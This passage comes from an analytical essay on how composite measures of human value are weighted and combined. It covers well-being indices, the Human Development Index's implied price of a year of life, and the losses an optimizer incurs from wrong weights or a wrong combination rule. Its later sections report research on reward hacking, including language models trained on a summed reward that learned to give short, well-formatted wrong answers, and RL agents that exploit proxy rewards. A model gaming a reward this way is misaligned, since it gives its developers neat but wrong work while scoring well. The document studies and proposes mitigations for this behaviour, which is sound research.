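Larroulet Philippi, also writing in 2026, proposes accepting that the weights depend on the outcome and choosing the outcome deliberately. The proposal is modeled on adaptedness in evolutionary biology, which is how well an organism fits its environment. A flying lemur has a gliding membrane, night vision and mottled fur. These traits have no common unit, but a biologist can weight each one by how well it predicts survival. The composite is an estimate of the lemur's chance of surviving, given its traits. If the biologist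 used reproduction as the outcome instead, the weights would rightly change, because the composite would summarize something else.

Larroulet Philippi calls such a composite a tailored aggregate. It needs a single, clearly stated criterion, and it is a summary or a predictor, not a cause. Tailoring seems to me the best answer to the complaint about unstable meanings, since two composites with different criteria can have different names. It works less well where no criterion stands out. Larroulet Philippi thinks a composite for mathematical ability could be tailored to graduation, but doubts that socioeconomic status has any suitable criterion.

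### Looking for a criterion for value

Reported satisfaction is an obvious candidate for measuring value as a whole. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 on health and 0.4 on friendship, but people get used to their state of health, so a unit of health raises their satisfaction rating by only 0.3, while a unit of friendship raises it by 0.4. A researcher who fits the weights to the ratings and rescales them to add up to 1 will get about 0.43 for health and 0.57 for friendship. By these weights, 0.75 units of friendship make up for the loss of a unit of health, when the correct figure is 1.5.

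The optimizer in this example will aim at the wrong thing even if it has a complete list of components and acts on the components themselves. This happens without anyone being flattered or coached, because the satisfaction rating is a reflective indicator of value and its distortions have become part of the weights. Fitting the weights to choices has the same drawback. Someone who takes a well-paid job with a long commute may have underestimated how much she would dislike the drive, and her mistake would lower the weight on free time. With either method, there is again a target separate from the data, and the optimizer can miss it.

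Ceriani, Gigliarano and Verme (2025), in *Optimizing Data-driven Weights In Multidimensional Indexes*, show how much such weights can depend on the statistical method. They fitted the weights in a well-being index to life satisfaction, using a 2013 survey of European households. One machine-learning method spread the weight fairly evenly. A Bayesian network, which is meant to identify which variables influence others, put nearly all of it on health and material deprivation. This moved Malta up the ranking of countries, and Latvia and Lithuania down.

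In the network, social participation was a consequence of life satisfaction, not an influence on it. If this is right, there is much less reason to give participation any weight. But the researchers had ruled out in advance that satisfaction could influence health, and not that it could influence participation, so the contrast between health and participation partly reflects their assumptions. They prefer the network because it alone met their six criteria, such as identifying the direction of influence, though they used two chatbots to help decide which methods met which criteria. Even a method that meets all six shows at most what makes people report satisfaction, which may not be what makes their lives good.

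A more objective criterion, such as length of life, avoids the trouble with ratings but is too narrow. The weight on friendship would be the number of years it adds, so a friendship that made someone's life much better without making it longer would get no weight.

There may be a general reason why no outcome can be used to estimate the weights. Edwards gives the example of a theory of how stress damages health, with health as the final outcome. To estimate weights for the symptoms that make up health, the researcher has to add consequences of health that are not in the theory. Value is a final outcome in a stronger sense, since it is supposed to be what other things are good for. Any outcome the researcher could use seems to be one component of value, a sign of value that may mislead, or value itself, which nobody can observe without already having the weights.

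This leaves people's considered judgments, which can test a proposed set of weights just as they can test a proposed list of components. A person who says she would not give up two close friends for slightly better health is judging the weights directly, though she may be wrong, rather than supplying an outcome for the composite to predict. Such judgments also fit the definitional reading better, because somebody chooses the weights of a true composite beforehand instead of estimating them from effects. Rhemtulla and colleagues note that composites with fixed weights avoid interpretational confounding for this reason.

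### Weights from data, from judgment and from both

People who build indices of well-being have had to choose weights anyway. Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, survey eight ways to choose them and sort these into data-driven, normative and hybrid.

Data-driven weights are calculated only from how the components are distributed in the population. In a poverty index by Desai and Shah, for example, the weight on an item is the share of people who are not deprived of it. If 90 percent of households have a refrigerator and 40 percent have a dryer, lacking a refrigerator counts 2.25 times as much as lacking a dryer. The components alone don't determine these weights, because the data supplied only the percentages, and Desai and Shah chose the rule that widely owned things matter more. If dryers became common, their weight would rise even if people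 cared about them no more than before.

Decancq and Lugo's main objection to this approach is David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. By this reasoning, facts about how many people own a dryer can't establish how much a dryer contributes to a good life, which is a question of value.

Normative weights come from somebody's judgment. Chowdhury and Squire asked development researchers around the world to rate the components of the Human Development Index from zero to ten. The average weights were not statistically different from the equal weights the index already used. Such a survey avoids Hume's objection but raises the question of whose judgment should count. Development researchers may value schooling more than farmers do, and using the researchers' weights would then mean measuring the farmers' lives by a standard that isn't theirs, which Decancq and Lugo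 call paternalism.

Hybrid weights combine facts about people's situation with their own valuations. In the Maldives, de Kruijk and Rutten used a household survey in which randomly chosen people ranked aspects of life by their importance for the standard of living. They turned the rankings into weights and averaged them. This improves on asking only experts, but the average still misrepresents anyone whose priorities are unusual. Decancq and Lugo grant that critics could accuse hybrid approaches of both faults.

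Whichever approach an analyst uses, the ratio of the weights fully determines the trade-off between two components only when the index is a weighted sum of components already on a common scale. In Decancq and Lugo's general formula, the trade-off also depends on how each component is rescaled before it enters the index and how easily one component can substitute for another.

A geometric mean uses the same weights as exponents, so the value of a life is health^0.6 × friendship^0.4. The trade-off rate is then 1.5 × friendship ÷ health instead of a constant 1.5. Making up for a small loss of health takes 2.4 times as much friendship for someone with health at 5 and friendship at 8, but only about 0.94 times as much for someone with health at 8 and friendship at 5. Each component is worth more when it is scarcer relative to the other, which many people find reasonable, but it means that the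 weights alone don't determine the trade-offs.

### The price of a year of life

The Human Development Index contains trade-offs that its designers probably did not intend. The United Nations Development Programme has published it since 1990 to compare countries by life expectancy, education and income. Each component gets a score from 0 to 1, depending on where the country lies between a floor and a ceiling, and income enters as a logarithm. The index used to be the ordinary average of the three scores. In 2010 it became their geometric mean (the cube root of their product), still with equal weights, so that a country could no longer make up for a low score in one area as easily with a high score in another.

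In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income per person would make up for the loss of one year of life expectancy under the new rule. The amount was about $9,000 a year in the richest countries, $5.51 in Liberia and $0.51 in Zimbabwe. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents a year and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised the country's score.

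Some difference between rich and poor countries is expected, since a dollar matters more to poorer people. But average income in the richest country was 460 times that in the poorest, while the price of a year of life was more than 17,000 times as high.

The cause lies in the combination of the geometric mean with the income floor. Under the 2010 formula, the price of a year of life was

income × ln(income ÷ income floor) ÷ (life expectancy − life-expectancy floor)

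The floors were $163 and 20 years. Zimbabwe had an income of $176 per person and a life expectancy of 47, so the formula gives a price of 176 × 0.077 ÷ 27, or about $0.50, for an extra year of life expectancy. Qatar had an income of $79,426 and a life expectancy of 76, which gives a price of about $8,800. The price in Zimbabwe would have been about $18 with the ordinary average and the same floors and ceilings.

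Zimbabwe's income was so close to the floor that its income score was barely above 0. In a geometric mean, a tiny gain in a score that low is proportionally large and outweighs a considerable loss elsewhere. In an earlier version of their survey, *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation*, Decancq and Lugo (2008) warn that when one component is at exactly 0, a geometric mean doesn't respond to any of the others. Longer lives would therefore not raise the overall score of a country whose income score was 0.

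Francisco Rodriguez defended the new index. According to Ravallion's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Rodriguez argued that the implied prices were irrelevant to the index and that calculating them was incorrect. He attributed the low figures to the index putting less weight on income as countries get richer, and praised the new rule for no longer treating the components as perfect substitutes.

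Ravallion answers that substitution between components is a matter of trade-offs, so Rodriguez could not consistently praise the one and dismiss the other. The weight on longevity itself had also fallen, especially in poor countries. And the designers could have used the Chakravarty index, a different formula that also makes the components imperfect substitutes and that Ravallion considers less objectionable.

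Rodriguez's first argument has some force if people use the index only to describe how countries are doing, because nobody then has to trade years of life for money at the prices it implies. But a government that tries to raise its score has a reason to make any trade that raises it, so the prices matter more to that government than anything else about the index.

The index in the 2025 report is still a geometric mean with equal weights. Life expectancy is scored on a range from 20 to 85 years, and income on a range from $100 to $75,000. The education score is the average of adults' mean years of schooling, scored out of 15, and the years a child can expect to spend in school, scored out of 18. The lower income floor makes a large difference to the poorest countries. For Zimbabwe, it raises the price of a year of life from about $0.50 to about $3.70 on the same figures, although the weight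 on life expectancy is one third in both cases.

### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

Calling weights arbitrary may mean only that data on the components do not determine them. This is true of every formative quantity, but it doesn't make all weights equally reasonable. Data on the sugar and arsenic in people's food do not show how much a gram of each should count in an index of diet, but weighting them equally would be absurd.

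"Arbitrary" can also mean that the weights are conventional, as driving on the right is. A convention settles on one of several options that would serve equally well. Reporting the Human Development Index on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100 is a convention, because it doesn't affect any comparison between countries. The choice of income floor is more than a convention, because changing it multiplied the price of a year of life in Zimbabwe by seven.

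Weights can also be arbitrary in the sense that nobody has a good reason for them. This is often true of equal weights, which Decancq and Lugo found to be the most common choice in indices of well-being. They also quote Chowdhury and Squire's remark that people universally consider equal weights wrong. Weights taken directly from a data set can be just as unjustified, as Desai and Shah's weight on dryers may be.

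Finally, there may be good reasons to reject most possible weights, but none to prefer any one of the rest. A parent may be sure that a child's health matters more than her piano lessons, and that the lessons matter somewhat, even if there is no fact about whether the right ratio is 8 to 1 or 9 to 1.

Data do not fix the weights of human value, but considered judgments can support some weights over others. If the composite is meant to be a discovery about what makes lives good, the weights can't be set by convention either, because a society could agree on weights and be wrong. The most plausible view is probably that the weights are determinate only within a range. How much this matters depends on how many comparisons come out the same whichever weights in the range are used.

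### Rankings that hold for every weight in a range

Judgments about particular trade-offs can narrow the range of weights. Take the person choosing between home exercise, training alone every evening, a year at a remote clinic and a walking club. Let w be the weight on health and 1 − w the weight on friendship. She is sure that one more unit of health is worth less than two units of friendship but more than half a unit. So w is less than 2(1 − w) and more than (1 − w)/2, which puts it between one third and two thirds. To avoid borderline cases, suppose the range runs from 0.35 to 0.65.

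| Plan | Change in value if w = 0.35 | If w = 0.5 | If w = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join a walking club | +0.83 | +0.75 | +0.68 |
| Exercise at home before work | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.65 |
| Train alone every evening | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Spend a year at a remote clinic | −0.95 | −0.50 | −0.05 |

Counting the option of changing nothing, there are five options and ten pairs to compare. Nine of the pairs rank the same way at every weight in the range. The walking club is best, exercise at home is second, and the clinic is worst. Only the comparison between training alone every evening and changing nothing depends on the weight, and its result changes at w = 0.5.

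The analyst only has to check the two ends of the range, because the difference in value between two plans is linear in w. A plan that is ahead at both ends is ahead everywhere in between. The same check works for a geometric mean, because its logarithm is a weighted sum. With more than two components, the analyst has to check every corner of the set of acceptable weights.

Decancq and Lugo present this approach as a way to avoid both Hume's objection and paternalism. However, it produces an incomplete ranking, in which some pairs of lives have no order. There are fewer unranked pairs if the range is narrow, or if people who do well on one component also tend to do well on the others. Analysts who also can't agree on a rule for combining the components can look for comparisons that hold under every rule with a few basic properties, but this usually leaves even more pairs unranked.

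With many components and little agreement about the weights, perhaps hardly any comparisons will hold under all the weights in dispute. Decancq and Lugo cite a 1987 study by Becker and colleagues that ranked 329 American metropolitan areas by variables such as climate, health, security and economic performance. Depending on the weights, 134 of the areas could come first and 150 could come last. Fifty-nine could come either first or last.

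An option can come first at every weight in a range and still be wrong because of something the range doesn't cover. Millimet and Paloyo (2026) point out in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices* that leaving a component out of a formative index is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. They also warn that, in statistical studies that use such indices, the usual robustness checks can't make up for a poor choice of measurement model. In the table above, time with family has a weight of zero in every column. If the walking club meets on the only evenings when she sees her children, the club could be the wrong choice even though it comes first at every weight from 0.35 to 0.65.

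## Optimizing a composite with the wrong weights or the wrong rule

If the weights on the components of human value are determinate only within a range, an optimizer will probably use weights that are at least slightly wrong. How much value is lost depends less on the size of the error than on which options are available and whether the components really combine by addition.

### The most that wrong weights can cost

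Suppose for now that value really is a weighted sum, and that the optimizer has every component on its list. Write w for the true weights and u for the optimizer's weights. Let x be the best available allocation by the true weights, and y the allocation the optimizer picks. The value of an allocation is a dot product, which means multiplying each component by its weight and adding the results. The loss is then

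loss = w·x − w·y = w·(x − y)

The optimizer picked y because nothing available scores higher by its own weights, so u·(x − y) can't be positive. Subtracting it from the loss therefore leaves the number the same or makes it larger:

loss ≤ w·(x − y) − u·(x − y) = (w − u)·(x − y)

In words, the loss is at most the error in the weights multiplied, as a dot product, by the difference between the two allocations.

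For example, suppose an optimizer has ten units of effort to divide between a person's health and her friendships. Both start at 0, and each unit of effort raises one of them by 1. The true weights are 0.49 on health and 0.51 on friendship, but the optimizer has them swapped. The best allocation puts all ten units into friendship, for a value of 5.1. The optimizer puts all ten into health, for a value of 4.9. It has reversed the whole allocation, but the loss is only 0.2. The bound is 0.02 × 10 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.4. The actual loss is 0.2 below the bound because the optimizer's choice scores 0.2 higher than the best allocation under the optimizer's own weights.

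The allocation is so extreme because, in a weighted sum, the tenth unit of health adds as much as the first. Everything therefore goes to the component that adds the most per unit of effort, whether its weight is 0.51 or 0.99.

Operations researchers face the same problem when they plan with estimated costs. They call the loss *regret*. *CaVE* (2023), a paper on this kind of planning, divides regret by the best achievable value to make problems of different sizes comparable. In the example, this gives 0.2/5.1, or about 4 percent.

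### Small errors and unlimited options

A small error in the weights often does no harm, because the best allocation stays the same. The error changes the choice only when two options are nearly tied, and then the wrong option is only slightly worse. *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) shows that for this reason the expected loss shrinks with the square of the error.

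Suppose the true weight on health varies evenly from 0 to 1 across a population, friendship has the remaining weight, and the optimizer overestimates everyone's weight on health by 0.02. With ten units to spend on each person, it chooses wrongly only for the 2 percent of people whose true weight is between 0.48 and 0.5. They lose 0.2 each on average, so the average loss across the population is 0.004. Doubling the error to 0.04 doubles both the number of people affected and their average loss, so the average loss across the population quadruples to 0.016.

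These results hold only if there is a limit on how far apart the options can be. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) bounds the expected regret by the squared error of the fitted model plus a term for noise, but both terms grow in proportion to the greatest distance between any two options. Without such a limit, a tiny error can cause unlimited loss. Suppose the optimizer can exchange friendship for health one for one, and friendship can fall without limit. Each exchange raises the optimizer's score by 0.02 and lowers true value by 0.02. Ten exchanges lower true value by 0.2, and a million lower it by 20,000, even though the optimizer's list of components is complete.

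The derivation also limits how far value can fall below its starting point. If x is the starting allocation instead of the best one, y still scores at least as high as x under the optimizer's weights, so the same steps apply. The fall in value is at most the error in the weights times the distance the optimizer moves, so an optimizer with slightly wrong weights can do little harm if it stays close to where it started.

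Wrong weights can also make the true reward rise and then fall, the pattern associated with Goodhart's law. Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. In the decision problems they study, the expected reward is a dot product, and the possible policies form a region with flat sides and corners. An optimizer first moves in the direction its reward favors, which usually raises the true reward too. When it reaches a side of the region, it has to turn along it, and the true reward may fall from then on.

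The example with ten units behaves this way if the optimizer starts with no effort spent and always moves in the direction that raises its score fastest. It spends effort on health and friendship in the ratio 0.51 to 0.49 until it has used all ten units, with health at 5.1 and friendship at 4.9. By the true weights, value has risen from 0 to about 5.0. The optimizer then moves effort from friendship to health until health is at 10 and friendship is at 0, and value falls to 4.9.

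Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping before such a fall. The designer has to know the largest possible angle between the true reward and the proxy, treated as directions in space, which is about 2.3 degrees in the example. The optimizer stops when its score is rising so slowly that the next step would be harmful under some true reward within that angle. Here it would stop at 5.1 and 4.9, which is better than continuing. But if the true weights had been 0.53 on health and 0.47 on friendship, which are just as far from the optimizer's weights, continuing would have produced a value of 5.3 instead of 5.0. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

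### The wrong rule of combination

Now suppose value is the geometric mean of health and friendship, √(health × friendship). With ten units to divide between them, the best split is 5 and 5, which gives a value of 5. The table shows what happens when the optimizer uses the right rule with the wrong weights, and when it uses a weighted sum instead.

| What the optimizer maximizes | Health | Friendship | True value |
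|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Geometric mean, weights 0.51 and 0.49 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.999 |
| Geometric mean, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 4.58 |
| Weighted sum, weights 0.51 and 0.49 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With the weighted sum, the optimizer destroys all the value in the person's life to raise its score from 5 to 5.1. Correcting the weights would not reliably prevent this. If both weights were 0.5, every way of dividing the ten units would score 5, so the optimizer could still choose 10 and 0 instead of 5 and 5. The rule of combination can therefore matter far more than the weights. In this example, a large error in the weights reduces the value by 8 percent, while the wrong rule with nearly perfect weights eliminates it.

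The wrong rule is also hard to detect in advance. For lives in which health and friendship are both between 4 and 6, the ordinary average and the geometric mean never differ by more than about 0.1. People's judgments about such lives would fit either rule, and an analyst might reasonably choose the simpler one. The two rules differ greatly only for extreme lives that nobody has observed, and those are the lives the optimizer goes on to create. This is extremal Goodhart, and it can happen even if the optimizer has listed every component and measures each one perfectly.

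The opposite mistake is less dangerous in this example. If value is a weighted sum but the optimizer maximizes an equally weighted geometric mean, it chooses 5 and 5. With true weights of 0.49 and 0.51, it loses 0.1 of a possible 5.1. With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it loses 4 of a possible 9. It never loses more than half of the best achievable value, whereas an optimizer that wrongly maximizes a weighted sum can lose all of it.

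### A model that learned to format wrong answers

Developers of language models often combine several rewards by adding them. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a weighted combination as a simple and common approach, and the survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes methods for handling multiple objectives as ways of building a calibrated weighted sum.

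Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, studied how such sums can go wrong. They trained language models to solve mathematics problems using the equally weighted sum of three rewards, each between 0 and 1. The accuracy reward checked the final answer. The format reward required a block of reasoning followed by a block containing the answer, and nothing else. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens (words or parts of words) and fell steadily to 0 at 3,000.

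Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together gained about 0.70, which outweighed the loss of 0.17 in accuracy. The model was increasingly giving short, properly formatted, wrong answers, which earn 2 points each. A correct answer that breaks both the format and length requirements earns only 1.

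The training method, GRPO, made it hard for the model to recover. The model writes a group of eight answers to each problem and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. If all eight are wrong but well formatted, they all earn 2 points, and the model learns nothing from that problem. If we assume for simplicity that all problems are equally hard and the eight answers are independent, about 9 percent of groups contain no correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, compared with about 47 percent at 0.090.

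Yuan and colleagues address this by changing the weights throughout training. Their method gives more weight to rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving, and less to rewards that are already high. The table shows average scores out of 100 on three mathematics tests for one model, Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
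| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

On AIME, the hardest of the three tests, training with fixed weights reduced accuracy from 26.0 to 6.8 percent, while adaptive weights raised it to 32.0 percent.

### Whether this is reward hacking

Yuan and colleagues call the failure aggregation-induced reward hacking. They stress that it can occur even when all three rewards are sound, because the problem comes from adding them with fixed weights.

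But if the goal is the equally weighted sum, training with fixed weights succeeded. It raised the average from 46.0 to 75.4, while the adaptive method reached only 66.8. Calling the result reward hacking makes sense only if the goal is something else, and Yuan and colleagues clearly care more about correct answers than neat ones. In that case, the equal weights were wrong from the start, and the dissolving argument's third premise was false.

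If format and length split the remaining weight equally, the adaptive run beats the fixed-weight run when accuracy has more than about 51 percent of the weight. The fixed-weight run still beats the untrained model unless accuracy has more than about 74 percent. For someone who gives accuracy 60 percent of the weight, training with fixed weights therefore improved the model, but less than training with adaptive weights did.

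A rule that counts format only when the answer is correct may describe the goal better, since a wrong answer is not much use however well formatted. The published scores are enough to rank the three models by the share of their answers that are both correct and properly formatted. For each test, this share can't exceed either the accuracy or the format score, and it must be at least their sum minus 100. Averaged over the tests, it is at least 39 percent for the adaptive run, between 32 and 38 percent for the fixed-weight run, and at most 26 percent for the untrained model. By this rule too, the adaptive run was the best, but the fixed-weight run was better than no training.

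The fall in accuracy shows that the sum gave the model credit for format and length even when the answer was wrong, which the designers probably never wanted. The lower accuracy alone isn't enough to conclude that the model got worse overall.

### Training that falls short of its own target

Yuan and colleagues also argue that training with fixed weights got stuck below the highest total reward it could have reached. This would be a problem even for someone who wanted the equally weighted sum.

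Other runs support it. In one, accuracy had twice the weight of every other reward throughout training. The model averaged 45.9 for accuracy, 97.2 for format and 97.1 for length, beating the equal-weight run on all three. Another run, which gave more weight to whichever rewards had recently improved most, averaged 51.2, 95.6 and 95.5. The equal-weight average of those scores is 80.7, compared with 75.4 for the run that was trained to maximize that average.

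This is a failure to maximize the proxy, not a gap between the proxy and the goal, so it doesn't count against the dissolving argument. But it means the best weights for training may differ from the weights in the goal, because the training weights also affect what the model has a chance to learn.

The training method also matters. GRPO discards information by adding the rewards before comparing answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that if one of two answers earns no reward, GRPO gives the other the same credit whether it earned one reward or two. Their method, GDPO, compares the answers on each reward separately and then adds the results. When Yuan and colleagues used GDPO with equal weights, accuracy was 52.5, 15 points higher than with GRPO, although the equal-weight average was almost the same, at 74.9. Two models can thus have nearly identical composite scores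 but very different strengths.

Most of the results come from single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance. Accuracy also didn't fall in every case. With a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, training with fixed equal weights raised accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9, and adaptive weights raised it only a little more, to 18.6.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task where models answered questions and cited sources. On one set of questions, training Llama-3.1-8B with fixed weights raised its citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness from 21.7 to 14.8. In one example, the correct answer was a person's name, but the model cited the right document and described a government department without giving the name. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent trained on a weighted sum got better at grounding its answers in sources, controlling costs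 and avoiding redundancy, but fewer of its answers exactly matched the correct ones.

The choice of weights mattered much less when the rewards tended to rise together. In general conversation, where the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, Qwen3-4B scored 78.9 overall with fixed weights and 79.5 with adaptive weights.

### Earlier experiments with misspecified rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tried to compare different kinds of reward errors in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine faulty proxies for the true reward in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing a patient's blood glucose and playing an Atari game. They sorted the proxies by type of error and tested whether more capable agents earned less of the true reward.

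| Error | What is wrong with the proxy | Proxies for which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It has the right components but gives them the wrong relative importance | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | It uses different components to capture the same concept | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | It measures the right components in only part of the relevant area or period | 1 of 1 |

In one ontological error, the proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Smaller neural networks learned to let a car merge onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it lengthened the average commute because the car on the ramp never finished its trip. The change was sudden, so the results from smaller networks gave little warning of it. Pan and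 colleagues saw such abrupt changes with four of the nine proxies.

These results fit the idea that wrong weights alone are often fairly harmless, but nine proxies are too few to establish it. The categories are also less distinct than they look. Pan and colleagues count ignoring the political cost of COVID restrictions as an ontological error, although it is an omitted component. One of the three apparently harmless misweightings, an Atari proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, did cause harm in another test. Larger networks didn't reduce the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it.

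*Correlated Proxies* (2024) returned to the traffic, COVID and glucose simulations. Every proxy correlated with the true reward under a reasonable starting policy, but optimizing it still led to reward hacking. The best defense was to keep the trained agent close to the starting policy in how often it was in each situation and took each action there, which worked better than constraining only its choice of actions. The bound on how far true reward can fall below its starting level suggests why, since the expected reward in these problems is a dot product between the rewards and those frequencies. Limiting how far the frequencies move therefore limits how much true reward the agent can lose.

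### Thresholds and non-linear rules

Another way to limit the damage from a weighted sum is to set a minimum for each component. Suppose value is again the geometric mean, but the optimizer must keep health and friendship at 4 or more each. Maximizing the weighted sum with weights 0.51 and 0.49 then gives 6 and 4, for a value of 4.90 instead of 0. The optimizer still has the wrong rule, but the minimums exclude the allocations where following it would lose the most value.

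Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tested reward thresholds on GPT-2, a small early language model that they trained to continue conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers judged quality by separate measures. When they maximized either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They therefore found the point where quality peaked and trained the model to reach each reward's level at that point, rather than maximize the rewards.

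This method doesn't require anyone to choose fixed weights. It raises the weight on a reward while the reward is below its threshold and lowers the weight once the reward reaches the threshold. Two versions of the method beat the best fixed weights found in ten trial runs. Thresholds that were 10 percent too high or too low gave worse results. The main drawback is that finding the thresholds requires measuring true quality at least occasionally. Later work has kept the general approach. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a widely studied form in which a model maximizes one main objective while meeting minimum requirements on the others.

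Designers can also make one reward depend on another. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within the limit. They wanted the model to put correctness first, so they reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. These reductions changed the share of responses over the limit on AIME problems by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly increased only at a weight of 0.25. A weighted sum can easily behave like this. In the example with ten units, too, changing a weight has no effect until another allocation becomes best.

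Changing the rule had a larger effect. When the model earned the length reward only for correct answers, its accuracy on AIME under GDPO was 57.7 percent, up from 53.1 percent with the plain sum, and the share of overlong responses was 12.3 percent, up from 0.2 percent. Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4 percent, and 85.6 percent of its responses were over the limit. Training with the new rule thus improved both measures, while training with the plain sum shortened responses but made them somewhat less accurate.

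A third approach is to transform a reward before adding it to the others. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) drew on the idea from economics that a starving person gains far more from a piece of bread than a well-fed person does. They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, to be helpful and harmless. In the version that worked best, a harmlessness score below 0 counted double, and a score h above 0 counted as ln(h + 1), so further gains added less and less.

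For example, an answer that scores 3 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness has a plain sum of 0, the same as an answer that scores 0 on both. After the transformation, the harmful answer gets 3 − 6 = −3 and the other still gets 0. A larger language model compared answers from a model trained on the transformed scores with answers from one trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, it chose the former in 75 percent of comparisons for harmlessness and 52 percent for helpfulness.

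The improvement seems to come mainly from the double penalty. Removing the logarithm changed the results only slightly, while removing the penalty made the model much less helpful, because it often avoided answering. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared their method only with an equally weighted sum, so a plain sum with more weight on harmlessness might have done about as well. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) gives more direct evidence that the rule itself matters. Adding transformed rewards favored answers that did well on both rewards, like a logical "and", and the trained models' two scores were similar more often than with a plain sum.

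Some designers use a geometric mean directly. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a system for ranking lists of items, combines its rewards this way and gives each one a small positive minimum, so that one very low score can't reduce the combined reward to zero. The paper notes that this rule doesn't guarantee an improvement on every objective. For instance, if health is at 1 and friendship at 9, moving both to 5 raises the geometric mean from 3 to 5 but lowers friendship by nearly half. The move is an improvement if value is a geometric mean, but if value is a weighted sum with 0.4 on health and 0.6 on friendship, it lowers value from 5.8 to 5.

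## Which structure human value has

The choice between a weighted sum and a geometric mean matters only if value is a composite of its indicators. If value is a hidden state behind people's ratings and choices, there is nothing to combine, and the main danger is that an optimizer will change the ratings and choices without changing the hidden state. Knowing which failure to guard against therefore requires some idea of which structure value has.

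### What correlations leave open

Suppose researchers put health and friendship on standardized scales and find a correlation of 0.5. A single hidden cause with a loading of about 0.71 on each would produce this correlation. So would a direct effect, in which one more unit of health adds half a unit of friendship because healthier people go out more. Borsboom and colleagues make the general point that indefinitely many theories can explain any set of data.

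An experiment can show whether a hidden cause explains the correlation between health and friendship or health affects friendship directly. If doctors raise people's health by one unit with a treatment that has no other direct effect, friendship stays the same in the first case and rises by 0.5 in the second.

The experiment still wouldn't show what happened to value, because nobody observes it. However, in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) derive a consequence of the reflective model that researchers can check without observing the hidden quantity. If a treatment affects the indicators only through that quantity, it must move them in proportion to their loadings. With three questions whose loadings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a treatment that raises value by 0.5 raises the average answers by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30.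 If the answers rise by 0.40, 0 and 0 instead, the treatment must have affected the first answer other than through value. The answers' relationships with any other variable, such as whether people die in the following years, must also be proportional to the loadings.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied this test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a widely used set of five statements that people rate from 1 to 7. The answers correlate well enough that a single factor seems to explain much of their variation. In a large survey of older Americans, higher scores on four of the statements were associated with a 15 to 28 percent lower risk of dying within four years, after adjustments for health, income and other factors. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing," the difference was only 2 percent and could easily have been chance. If one hidden level of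 satisfaction accounted for all the links between the answers and death, a mismatch this large would have a probability of about 1 in 90 billion. A second test, which allows the errors in the answers to be correlated, also rejected the model.

This result doesn't prove that satisfaction is a composite, because there may be several hidden quantities, or the things the statements describe may have effects of their own. Passing the test with many treatments and outcomes would be good evidence, though not proof, that a scale is reflective.

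The test can also expose some manipulation, because coaching people on one question changes that answer but not the others. But a real improvement in one component of a composite can produce the same pattern. Curing someone's illness, for example, raises her answers about health but may not change her answers about friends. A failed test therefore shows that a change in a single hidden quantity can't fully explain the answers, but the person's life may still have improved.

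VanderWeele and Vansteelandt add that an intervention can change the correlations between answers. If a new treatment directly affects the answers to two of the questions and becomes common, a one-factor model that used to fit the questionnaire may stop fitting it. Researchers who validated a questionnaire before anyone optimized for its score would have to validate it again.

### Whether a total has effects of its own

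As total cholesterol illustrated, a composite makes sense as a single cause only if its components have the same effect, a requirement that *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* calls Non-Ambiguity. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give two hypothetical versions of the cholesterol case, with made-up risks of heart disease:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk if HDL protects and LDL harms | Risk if only the total matters |
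|---|---|---|---|---|
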